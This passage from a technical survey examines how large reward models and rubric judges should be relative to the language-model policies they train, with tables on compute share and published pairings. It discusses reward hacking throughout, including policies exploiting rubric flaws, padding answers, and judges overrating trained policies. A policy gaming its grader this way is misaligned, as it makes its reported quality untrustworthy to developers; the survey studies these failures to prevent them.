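| Reward model, 27 billion | 50.6 | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Reward model, 70 billion | 35.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| Fixed rubrics from a 235-billion model | 58.5 | 15.7 | 2.5, plus writing the rubrics |
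| Generator trained with the policy, 8 billion | 67.1 | 21.0 | 3.0 |

The smallest grader produced the best policy, but the 70-billion-parameter reward model did suspiciously badly. It was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter generator on four of six preference benchmarks, yet the policy trained with it scored worse on AlpacaEval than the untrained policy. The training settings may not have suited it, and a reward model of similar size did best in the Nemotron comparison.

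A comparison among rubric generators is fairer. With the same 8-billion-parameter verifier, the trained 8-billion-parameter generator picked the better answer on 54.9% of JudgeBench pairs, against 42.8% for an untrained generator four times as large. Replacing the verifier with a 235-billion-parameter model added only 6 points.

The researchers also tested whether the grader has to keep adapting. After one round, they trained the improved policy further with either the existing generator or one updated on the policy's new answers. The updated generator produced larger gains on all four benchmarks of open-ended writing and chat. Training the generator further on the original policy's answers could make it worse. These results are direct evidence that a grader can become outdated as its policy improves, and that retraining it at the same size helps.

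The method saves memory because the generator, verifier and policy can take turns on the same processors. But it uses 3.0 times the baseline computation, which is more than the 70-billion-parameter reward model used, and that figure includes the policy's training but apparently not the generator's. The extra computation goes into retraining and longer inference instead of more parameters.

Other projects also update rubrics during training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) divides training between the policy and the rubric generator according to how informative the rewards are. A baseline in *EvoRubrics* (2026) uses a strong outside model to compare answers and add criteria throughout training, which leaves developers dependent on that model.

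### Repairing rubrics before training

Developers can also look for flaws in a rubric before the policy finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as an attacker to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For example, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if it lowers the bad answer's score and passes a review. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

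The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing an answer, so concrete examples mattered. The rubrics barely grew, with the average number of criteria on JudgeBench rising from 4.36 to 4.66.

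A better rubric can partly make up for a weaker judge. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.5% with repaired rubrics, while the stronger GPT-4.1 scored 65.6% with the original ones. The repaired rubrics state facts that the judge would otherwise have to supply.

In reinforcement learning, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and benchmark. Their advantage over the original rubrics was smaller for policies that started out better. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, the advantage was 6.2 points for the weakest of three policies and 0.7 for the strongest. The strongest policy may have had less room to improve.

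Developers make the repairs only once per prompt, however long the training run. The attacker's ability could still limit the method, since a policy might find a flaw that the attacker missed. A stronger policy may therefore need a stronger attacker, in which case the attacker, rather than the grader, would have to grow with the policy.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *ImpossibleRubrics* that the model writing the rubric matters too. They asked eleven models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence contained no prevention trials. Under one rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained the problem scored 36.

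A strong attacker exploited 8% to 15% of the rubrics written by the most capable group of models and 26% of those written by the smallest. These rates depend heavily on the final checker. On a harder subset, changing only the checker's configuration moved the rate between 33% and 76%. The ranking suggests that more capable models write safer rubrics, but the study held the attacker fixed, so it doesn't show how quickly rubric writers must improve as attackers improve.

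### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly drops some criteria from the reward at each training step. The remaining criteria are the same for every answer to a prompt, so the scores stay comparable. The method needs no new labels or extra calls to the judge.

Suppose two answers each lead the group's average by 4 points. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion worth 4 points, and the second from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 points and the second has a standard deviation of 1. The training signal is therefore noisier for the answer that depends on one criterion, which should slow the learning of a trick that satisfies only that criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

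They trained policies of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied the gold scores on separate benchmarks. The gold scores below are averages over steps 400 to 600, both without dropout and with about half the criteria dropped.

| Policy parameters | Medicine, gold score | Science, gold score | Gap between judges without dropout, medicine / science |
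|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 → 16.3 | 34.4 → 37.8 | 50.0 / 48.1 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 → 26.2 | 41.6 → 43.7 | 46.9 / 46.6 |
| 8 billion | 28.2 → 30.1 | 50.4 → 57.4 | 40.3 / 37.2 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. The method is weaker when criteria repeat one another, because if three criteria check the same thing, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping repeated criteria as a group improved the results further.

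The best gold score during training was nearly the same with and without dropout, so developers who can stop at the peak gain little from dropout. Finding the peak takes a better judge, though, and the gold judge costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't afford to run the gold judge often.

In the runs without dropout, the training judge overrated the 8-billion policy less than it overrated the smaller ones in both subjects, using the same rubrics for all of them. As in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, larger policies did not need a larger judge to keep the overrating from increasing. One reason may be that a more capable policy actually meets more of the criteria, which leaves fewer for the judge to credit by mistake.

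## Which grader sizes developers have paired with which policies

Some developers have published the grader sizes they chose for their policies. Most report a single choice, so their papers rarely show whether a grader of another size would have done better. But the papers show which combinations have produced usable models, and often why the developers chose them.

### From matched sizes to one reward model for every policy

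*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes two policies, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, that OpenAI trained to summarize Reddit posts. Each policy had a reward model of the same size. Its value function, a third network that PPO uses to predict how much reward an answer will earn, was also that size.

The researchers gave each policy a reward model of the same size but did not explain why. They could have used a grader larger than either policy, since they had also trained reward models at seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1%.

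Making the reward model the same size as the policy did not prevent overoptimization. As the researchers weakened the KL penalty, human labellers judged the summaries better at first and then worse. At the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. Sizes alone therefore don't show whether a pairing works, because that depends on how hard the developers optimize.

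Two years later, OpenAI stopped matching the reward model's size to the policy's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all trained against one 6-billion-parameter reward model. That reward model was 4.6 times the size of the smallest policy and about one twenty-ninth the size of the largest.

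The researchers thought a 175-billion-parameter reward model might reach a lower validation loss. But large reward models trained less stably, which made them a poor starting point for the value function. Using 175 billion parameters for both the reward model and the value function would also have greatly increased the computation PPO needed. Sharing one reward model across policies made it easier to isolate the effect of policy size. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models "led to equally strong PPO models".

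That remark is the closest any of these recipes comes to comparing a matched grader with a much smaller one, and it favours the smaller. It is weak evidence because the researchers give no figures and a KL penalty restrained the policies. In a longer or less restrained run, the small reward model might have failed first. Still, OpenAI trusted the small reward model's scores enough to use them to decide when to stop training the 175-billion-parameter models it compared with InstructGPT.

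In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used both matched and shared reward models in the robustness test described earlier. In the most extreme pairing, they trained a policy against a reward model 4,000 times its size. They found it interesting that policies more than fifty times smaller than the models used to collect the comparison data could improve at all.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta's researchers separated them because the two goals can conflict, and a single model might confuse a helpful answer with an unsafe one. PPO used the safety score when the researchers had tagged the prompt as risky or when that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

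Meta built reward models at several sizes, up to 70 billion parameters. Larger ones were more accurate, and accuracy was still rising with more data. In each round of training, the researchers scored the policy's answers with "the best reward model accessible at the time". A reward model of the largest size would have had as many parameters as the largest policy, and two together would have had twice as many.

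Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, then fine-tuned the smaller policies on the answers the grader scored highest. The grader did not score the smaller policies' own answers in that stage, so the ratio of its size to theirs is not meaningful there.

In the later PPO stage, Meta set the KL penalty's weight at 0.01 for its 7- and 13-billion-parameter policies and at 0.005 for its 34- and 70-billion-parameter ones. A lower weight lets a policy move further for the same gain in reward, so Meta may have optimized its larger policies harder, and harder optimization would call for a better grader. To check whether the policies were exploiting the reward model, Meta also scored them with a more general one trained on public data. The two scores had not diverged, and the researchers suspected that updating the reward models between rounds had helped.

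### Several graders for one policy

*Nemotron-Cascade* describes policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters trained against a 72-billion-parameter reward model, 9 times the size of the smaller policy and 5.1 times the size of the larger. The researchers chose it because larger reward models performed better on answers unlike their training data in the comparison described earlier.

That reward model was the first of several graders. After the human-preference stage, the researchers trained the same policies on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, then on maths graded by a rule-based checker and code graded by running tests. In the last stage, on repairing real software, another 72-billion-parameter model judged how closely the policy's fix resembled a human programmer's.

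Grading by rules alone caused problems in the instruction stage. If a prompt asks for a summary of under 300 words, a badly written 250-word summary earns full reward, and in early experiments the policy's answers to ordinary requests got worse. For their 14-billion-parameter policy, the researchers therefore gave 0 to any answer that broke an instruction. Other answers earned 1, plus a number between 0 and 1 based on the score from the large reward model, which could account for qualities the rules missed.

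In the repair stage the large grader added much less. The researchers compared it with a simple program that measures the text overlap between the two fixes. The table shows the percentage of bugs that a 14-billion-parameter policy fixed, averaged over four attempts. For the first column the researchers supplied the files that needed changing, and for the second a search procedure picked four files that seemed relevant.

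| Grader in the repair stage | Correct files supplied | Files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this stage) | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Text overlap, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Model with 72 billion parameters | 43.0 | 42.3 |

A grader with no parameters achieved at least four-fifths of the larger grader's gain, and the remaining difference could be noise. Both graders had a correct fix to compare with, and that reference accounted for most of the gain. This fits the earlier finding that a small reward model can train a larger policy when it has reference answers.

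DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, used its largest model as its own grader for tasks that are hard to check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the model judged its answers to these tasks against written rubrics, while rules and test cases covered the tasks that are easy to check. The researchers trained the model to judge and to answer at the same time, applying reinforcement learning to its verdicts too. According to the researchers, the model uses its own reasoning when it judges, which makes the scores robust and reduces the need for human labels.

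When a policy grades its own answers, the size ratio is 1 however large the policy becomes. If every developer adopted this approach, graders would grow exactly as fast as policies, but only because of the design, so the match would not show how large a grader a policy needs. A policy that grades itself will also probably miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

The model DeepSeek released learned from specialist models rather than directly from these graders. The researchers first trained separate specialists for different domains and reasoning modes, then trained one final model to match the word probabilities of more than ten of them. This method, called on-policy distillation, replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning. The specialists supplied no reward in the usual sense, but they steered the final model as a grader would. If each was as large as the final model, together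 they had more than ten times its parameters.

### Total and active parameters

Many recent models have two sizes, a total parameter count and an active parameter count. These mixture-of-experts models divide part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, each such layer chooses 6 of 384 experts and adds one that is always active. The total count determines how much memory the model takes up, and the active count roughly determines the computation per token.

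| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

Whether we count total or active parameters can change which model is larger. If a developer trained V4-Flash against a 72-billion-parameter reward model like Nvidia's, which uses all its parameters for every token, the reward model would have a quarter as many total parameters as the policy but 5.5 times as many active ones. With V4-Pro, the ratios would be about 0.05 and 1.5.

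Counting active rather than total parameters also changes the exponent g. V4-Pro has 5.6 times the total parameters of V4-Flash but only 3.8 times the active ones. If a conventional grader grew 3.8-fold between the two, g would be 1 by active parameters (the grader grows in proportion to the policy) and about 0.77 by total parameters (the grader grows more slowly than the policy).

The grader can also be the mixture-of-experts model and the policy the conventional one. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a judge that has 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. The judge is five times the size of the policy by total parameters but less than half its size by active parameters.

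Total parameter count is probably the better guide to how much knowledge a grader can store, and the active count matters more for its share of compute. Neither measures how good a model is, particularly across generations. Before post-training, V4-Flash outperformed the older V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, with well under half as many parameters by either count.

### The pairings side by side

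The table lists the pairings by year. It includes the experiments of Hou and colleagues and of Mahmoud and colleagues, described earlier, because they cover sizes that developers use. Where a ratio involves a mixture-of-experts model, the table shows which parameter count the ratio uses.

| Source | Policy parameters | Grader | Size ratio | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Reward model of the same size | 1 | None stated |
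| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Reward model, 6 billion | 4.6, 1 and 0.03 | Stability, computation, easier comparison |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 13 million to 52 billion | Reward model of the same size, or 52 billion | 1, or 1 to 4,000 | Test of robustness |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 70 billion | Two reward models, up to 70 billion each | At most 1 each | Best available |
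| Hou and colleagues, 2024 | 9 to 200 billion | Reward model, 32 billion | 3.6 to 0.16 | Comparison of sizes |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025 | 8 and 14 billion | Reward model, 72 billion, then rules, tests and a 72-billion similarity judge | 9 and 5.1 | Better on unfamiliar answers |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026 (strong judge) | 7 billion | Rubric judge, 120 billion total | 17 (total) | Agreement with stronger models |
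| Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026 (weak judge) | 7, 14 and 32 billion | Rubric judge, size not disclosed | Unknown | Example of a weak, cheap judge |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | 284 billion total, 13 billion active; 1.6 trillion total, 49 billion active | The policy itself, with rubrics; rules and tests where possible | 1 (both counts) | Robust scores, few human labels |
| Ryu and colleagues, 2026 | 7 billion | Rubric judge, 35 billion total, 3 billion active | 5 (total), 0.4 (active) | Agreement with stronger models |

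Policies have improved when trained against reward models a twenty-ninth of their size and against ones many times larger, so reinforcement learning doesn't require a particular size ratio to work. This rules out only the strictest version of the claim that reward models must grow with policies, which is that a policy gains nothing from a much smaller reward model. A 175-billion-parameter policy trained against a 6-billion-parameter reward model might still have improved more with a larger one.

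The largest ratios are all for small policies. No policy in the table with 70 billion parameters or more had a single grader larger than itself. Availability explains this pattern at least as well as the idea that larger policies need relatively smaller graders, which would put g below 1. Someone training an 8-billion-parameter policy can download a 72-billion-parameter model and turn it into a reward model in one pass over the preference data. A developer training its largest model has nothing bigger to start from, and would have to pretrain a larger model to grade it.

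Most failures are also missing from the table because developers seldom publish a pairing that collapsed. The exceptions, such as the unstable small policies in Anthropic's experiments, come from papers that studied size deliberately. Even if most pairings with a ratio of 0.03 fail, the published one would still be the one that worked. The table also leaves out how far each policy moved from its starting point, although the theory and the 2022 experiments both suggest that this largely determines how good a grader has to be.

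The question matters most for the largest policies, where there is the least evidence. One developer let its policy judge itself, but that does not show what others do. The leading closed laboratories disclose little about their graders, and often not even the size of the models they sell. When researchers use one of those laboratories' models as a judge, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini, nobody outside the company can work out the ratio of grader size to policy size.

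### How researchers choose a grader

Researchers who train with rubrics usually take an existing language model as the judge, so they can test several before choosing one. Mahmoud and colleagues ranked their candidates by agreement with a panel of frontier models. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than GPT-OSS-120B, which they used as their strong judge. The researchers observe that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

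Ryu and colleagues needed a judge that could make five kinds of decision, including whether an answer meets a criterion and whether each sentence is factually correct. They had five candidates judge 40 answers to medical questions, all written by the untrained policy. As a reference, they used the majority verdicts of three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, on the same answers. They then calculated the correlation between each candidate's decisions and the reference, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

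| Candidate judge | Total / active parameters | Meets the criterion | Factually correct | Average of all five decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 / 3 billion | 0.719 | 0.703 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 / 10 billion | 0.735 | 0.542 | 0.696 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion total | 0.606 | 0.677 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | not disclosed | 0.639 | 0.579 | 0.644 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion total | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.553 |

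They chose the model with the highest average, which was less than a third the size of the two largest candidates. Its lead was small, and 40 answers are too few to confirm it. The 122-billion-parameter model did better on three of the five decisions but had a lower average, mainly because it was poor at spotting factual errors. The size of the policy played no part in the choice.

A test like this measures the grader on answers the policy wrote before training. The earlier results with GPT-4o-mini and RewardBench showed that such tests poorly predict how reliable a grader will remain during training.

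Size is no better a guide to a grader's quality across model families and generations. The judge that Ryu and colleagues chose has nearly the same total and active parameter counts as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the older model that rarely agreed with Mahmoud's panel. Both tests used answers from the same 7-billion-parameter policy, though they measured agreement differently. Among Nvidia's 14-billion-parameter reward models, the one built on Qwen2.5 scored 93.2 on RewardBench, while the one built on Qwen3 in reasoning mode scored 46.4, worse than guessing. Nvidia's researchers suspected that Qwen3's makers had tuned it mainly for maths and code.

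What the judge has to decide can matter more than its size. The usual rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, which Ryu and colleagues call recall. They added a second quantity, precision, which is the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. In its simplest form their reward is

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

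An answer that meets 80% of the criteria but in which only 25% of the sentences are useful scores 0.38. One that meets 60% of the criteria with 60% useful sentences scores 0.60, so padding no longer raises the score.

The researchers trained the same policy with each reward, using the same 35-billion-parameter judge. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained policy's answers to medical questions with the untrained policy's answers. The policy trained with the usual reward won 3.1% of the comparisons, while the one trained with the new reward won 68.0%. The latter's answers were less than half as long, and its recall was only about 3 points lower.

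## What share of training compute the grader takes

The grader's share of training compute depends on its size, how much text it processes, and which parts of its training the developer counts.

### What to count

The narrowest count covers only the output head and the fine-tuning on preference pairs that turn an existing language model into a grader. The head is tiny even in elaborate designs. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make reward models less sensitive to length and flattery by splitting the model's internal summary of an answer into two parts. One part, with 128 numbers, determines the reward, and the other, with 512, is meant to absorb whatever is irrelevant. For a model whose internal state has 4,096 components, the added layers have about 8 million parameters, or 0.1% of a 7-billion-parameter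 reward model.

Fine-tuning takes more compute because every labelled pair passes through the whole network, so the compute needed grows with the grader even if the labels stay the same. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so the labels on the 82,000 pairs that Nvidia's researchers used hold at most about 10 kilobytes, whether the grader has 7 billion parameters or 72 billion.

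A broader count also includes scoring answers during reinforcement learning, and the broadest adds pretraining the language model that the grader is built on. The grader can't judge without that pretraining but, as argued earlier, most of what it learns there is general knowledge that the policy needs too. Developers also usually have the language model already.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. The model sizes come from *Nemotron-Cascade*, and the text lengths are round guesses.

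Suppose an 8-billion-parameter policy writes 3,000 tokens for each prompt, mostly reasoning, and the last 600 are the answer a user would see. A 72-billion-parameter reward model reads only the answer, as Nvidia's did when its policies reasoned before answering.

Passing one token through a model once takes computation roughly proportional to the model's parameters (its active parameters, for a mixture-of-experts model). The policy needs about four passes' worth per token. Writing the token takes one. Training on it takes another forward pass, plus a backward pass that costs about as much as two forward ones. The reward model needs one pass per token, because it reads the answer and doesn't learn from it. In billions of parameters times tokens, each answer costs

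policy: 8 × 3,000 × 4 = 96,000

grader: 72 × 600 × 1 = 43,200

The grader is nine times the size of the policy but uses only about 31% (43,200 / 139,200) of the compute in the reinforcement learning stage. This is because it processes a fifth of the text and doesn't run the compute-heavy training passes.

Now replace the policy with one of 400 billion parameters and keep the same reward model. The policy's cost rises to 4,800,000, and the grader's share falls to about 0.9%. If the developers instead keep the ratio of 9 to 1, the reward model has 3.6 trillion parameters and the share is 31% again. In general,

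share = s × r / (s × r + 4)

where s is the size ratio and r is the number of tokens the grader processes for each token the policy writes. In the first case s is 9 and r is 0.2.

The next table applies the different counts to the same example. The example assumes that the reward model makes one training pass over 82,000 pairs, with 600 tokens in each answer, and that reinforcement learning lasts 800 steps with 1,024 answers each. Nvidia's researchers used those numbers of pairs, steps and answers. The example also assumes that both models were pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, an invented figure.

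| What counts as the grader, and out of what | 8-billion policy, 72-billion grader | 400-billion policy, 72-billion grader | 400-billion policy, 3.6-trillion grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, out of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 16% | 0.5% | 16% |
| Scoring, out of reinforcement learning | 31% | 0.9% | 31% |
| Fine-tuning and scoring, out of both stages | 42% | 1.4% | 42% |
| The same plus the grader's pretraining, out of all training of both models | 90% | 15% | 90% |

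The share varies by a factor of six or more depending on how compute is counted, but in every row it falls as the policy grows if the grader stays the same size, and holds steady if the grader grows too. The last row does not apply when a policy grades itself, because the policy and grader share one pretraining run.

The example leaves out the prompt. If each prompt has 500 tokens and both models process it in full, the share in the first case rises from 31% to 41%. The reward model also read everything Nvidia's policy had written when the policy answered without reasoning first or failed to finish its reasoning. With r equal to 1, the share is 9/13, or 69%, however long the answer is.

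Nvidia also used the reward model in only part of its reinforcement learning. The preference stage ran for about 800 steps, with answers of up to 12,000 tokens. The maths stage that followed used a rule-based checker instead and ran for a few hundred steps, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens at first and 40,000 by the end. Counting both stages would lower the reward model's share of compute considerably.

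### Judges that write out their reasoning

A grader that reasons in text has to process what it writes as well as what it reads. Suppose the 72-billion-parameter grader reads the 600-token answer and then writes 2,000 tokens before its verdict. Its compute per answer rises from 43,200 to 187,200, and its share of training compute rises from 31% to 66%. With the 400-billion-parameter policy, the same grader's share is 3.8%.

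Rubrics can raise the grader's share. If the judge checks ten criteria one at a time, rereading the answer and writing 200 tokens for each, it processes 8,000 tokens per answer. It then takes 86% of training compute for the small policy and 11% for the large one. Even a judge with 8 billion parameters would take 40% for the small policy, more than the 72-billion-parameter reward model takes when it only reads the answer.

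Longer reasoning by the judge could in principle keep its share of compute constant even as it gets smaller relative to the policy. A 72-billion-parameter judge would have to process about 30,000 tokens per answer, ten times as many as the policy writes, to take 31% of the compute alongside a 400-billion-parameter policy. Developers might do this on hard tasks, but larger policies don't require it.

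In their short-story experiments, Raychev and colleagues used a single verdict from the reasoning judge for each order of the two stories to save computation, although a majority vote over 5 or 16 verdicts was modestly more accurate. Their answer-only judges also read every story twice, because each pair appeared in both orders. With r equal to 2, the formula gives a compute share of about 64% for the 14-billion-parameter judge when it trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, and about 7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter judge.

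These figures count arithmetic operations, which are a poor guide to processor time. A model can read a whole answer in parallel but has to write one token at a time, and writing leaves much of the processor idle. The research organization Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a processor's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%, because much of reinforcement learning is generating text. A reward model that only reads should therefore take a smaller share of processor time than of operations, but a judge that writes at length loses that advantage.

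### When a constant share is the best choice

So far the grader's size has been an input. A developer with a fixed budget might instead ask how to divide it between the two models. Suppose the quality of the trained policy is

quality = a × log(policy size) + b × log(grader size)

and that each model's cost is proportional to its size. If the developer spends a fraction x of the budget on the grader, the grader's size is proportional to x and the policy's to 1 − x. The part of quality that depends on x is

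a × log(1 − x) + b × log(x)

Its slope is b/x − a/(1 − x), which is zero when

x = b / (a + b)

Under this formula, the grader's best share of compute does not depend on the budget. A developer with a hundred times more compute should therefore make both models a hundred times larger, which is growth in proportion (g = 1). The formula has no term that makes large policies need large graders, but the grader should still grow because, whenever it has fallen behind, doubling it takes little compute compared with doubling the policy.

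Raychev and colleagues fit their Elo ratings with a formula of this form. Their answer-only coefficients, 176 points per doubling of the policy and 136 per doubling of the judge, give a best grader share of 136/312, or 44%. The coefficients for reasoning judges give 49%. Under the answer-only fit, a 25% grader share would put the rating 37 Elo points below the optimum, which is less than the fit's typical error of 51. A 10% share would put it 170 points below.

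The size of a grader that takes 44% of the compute depends on how much text it reads. If it reads every token twice, as the judge did in these experiments, it is about 1.5 times the policy's size. If it reads only a fifth of the text, as in the worked example, it is about 15 times the policy's size.

Raychev and colleagues warn against this use of their fit, which rests on only 16 runs. They did not repeat any run to measure chance variation, and they used the same gold judge to score the policies and to choose which snapshots to count.

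The fit can do badly on this question, even on the paper's own data. Two pairings each had 12 billion parameters in total, one with an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge, the other with those sizes swapped. With answer-only judges, the fit favours the pairing with the larger policy by 40 points, but the actual difference was 132. With reasoning judges, the fit favours that pairing by 3 points, but the other won by 86. The researchers add that a total parameter count isn't a compute budget, especially when one of the judges writes out its reasoning.

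The policy coefficient also includes the advantage a larger model has before reinforcement learning begins, which comes from pretraining compute, not the budget for this stage. A larger policy costs more every time someone uses it, while the developer stops paying for the grader when training ends. Counting deployment costs would therefore favour a smaller policy and a larger grader.

The constant share also depends on the logarithm. Suppose the returns to enlarging the grader run out, so that its contribution to quality is −B/G^γ, where G is the grader's size and B and γ are positive constants. Setting the marginal gain per unit of cost equal for the two models gives

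g = 1 / (1 + γ)

and the ratio of grader spending to policy spending falls as G^(−γ). With γ = 1, g is 0.5 and each tenfold increase in the grader cuts the ratio to a tenth. With γ close to zero, g is close to 1 and the share barely moves.

Dou and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. Validation loss fell in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.0425. If a grader's contribution to the policy followed that loss, g would be 0.96, and the grader's compute relative to the policy's would fall by only 9% each time the grader grew tenfold. That is a big assumption, because their reward models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference tests, yet the larger one trained better policies. Its advantage ranged from 0.6 points for two policies to 3.6 for another.

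### What grader training has cost

Yang and colleagues come closest to publishing a grader's share of a training run. On one machine with eight Nvidia H20 processors, training a 7-billion-parameter reward model for maths took 6.5 hours, and training a policy of the same size against it with PPO took 26.1 hours. For dialogue, the figures were 4.0 and 22.3 hours. Training the reward model therefore took 20% of the combined time for maths and 15% for dialogue.

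These percentages leave out the scoring done during PPO, which can be estimated roughly by counting passes. For each token, PPO needs four passes through the policy, one through the frozen starting policy used for the KL penalty, four through the value function, which both predicts and learns, and one through the reward model. If all four networks are the same size, scoring is a tenth of the work, or about 2.6 of the 26.1 hours, which brings the reward model's share of the whole maths run to about 28%. The value function could reasonably be counted too, since it is only used to predict the reward, and that would raise the share to about 60%. GRPO, which Nvidia's researchers used, has no value function.

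Yang and colleagues also trained reward models of three sizes on the maths data. The accuracy columns show how often each one preferred the better solution on two of the harder tests.

| Reward model parameters | Training time | Accuracy, MATH | Accuracy, GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.8 hours | 51.8% | 59.5% |
| 7 billion | 6.5 hours | 58.4% | 66.2% |
| 72 billion | 26.5 hours | 63.5% | 69.8% |

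Increasing the reward model from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied training time by eight, while increasing it from 7 to 72 billion multiplied it by only four, so hours are a loose measure of compute per parameter. Changing the design added much less time than increasing the size. A 7-billion-parameter reward model with a split internal summary took 6.5 hours to train, compared with 6.2 for an ordinary one. The split raised average accuracy from 67.9% to 70.1% on the tests closest to the training data and from 83.0% to 85.6% on the others.

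Some graders have had their own large pretraining runs. In POLAR, Dou and colleagues further trained existing language models on text from a pool of 184 other models and saved checkpoints. For each passage, one model in the pool wrote two continuations and another wrote one. The reward model learned, through the Bradley–Terry formula, to score the pair from the same model higher than a pair from different models. This stage needed no human labels. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on 3.6 trillion tokens.

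| Stage | H800 processors × hours | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pretraining, 1.8-billion reward model | 320 × 57 | 18,240 |
| Extra pretraining, 7-billion reward model | 912 × 175 | 159,600 |
| Fine-tuning on human rankings, 7-billion reward model | 16 × 0.5 | 8 |
| One PPO run, policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters | 32 × 48 | 1,536 |
| One PPO run, policy of 32 billion parameters | 64 × 72 | 4,608 |

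The stage that used human judgements took 0.5% of the combined compute for fine-tuning and one of the smaller PPO runs. If the grader's compute also includes the extra pretraining, its share is 99%. Neither figure includes scoring, generating the 3.6 trillion tokens or the original pretraining of the language model. The researchers expect that generating such data costs considerably more than preparing ordinary pretraining text.

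A developer does the extra pretraining once and can then use the reward model many times. About 104 of the smaller PPO runs would use as much compute as pretraining the 7-billion-parameter grader. A company that trains many versions of its policy could reach that number, but a university group probably would not. One 8-billion-parameter policy had an average score of 56.5 before reinforcement learning, 60.8 after reinforcement learning with a reward model that lacked the extra pretraining, and 63.2 with one that had it.

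*WorldPM* describes a different kind of preparation, which used preference data from the start. Researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University trained models of several sizes in a single pass over 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counting the answer with more net votes as the better one. The votes cost less than hired annotators because users had already cast them. The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which the researchers took as a sign that it had found a more general representation of preferences.

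The compute is not reported, so this comparison is rough. If a question and one answer together average 500 tokens (an invented figure), the pairs contain 15 billion tokens. POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model trained on 240 times as many. Allowing for the difference in size, training it would have taken more than twenty times as much compute as training the 72-billion-parameter model.

Such preparation seems to help more when fewer labels come afterwards. In the WorldPM experiments, it helped most when only a few thousand human preferences were available for fine-tuning. With the 82,000 pairs that Nvidia's researchers had, starting from WorldPM helped only early in fine-tuning.

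POLAR's reward model also trained better policies than a fine-tuned version of WorldPM with ten times as many parameters, for all four policies that Dou and colleagues tried. Some of this advantage comes from POLAR's reference answers. The comparison still suggests that developers can use more compute to prepare a small grader and save compute on every answer it scores, which becomes more worthwhile as they plan to score more answers.

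### Graders without parameters can still take time

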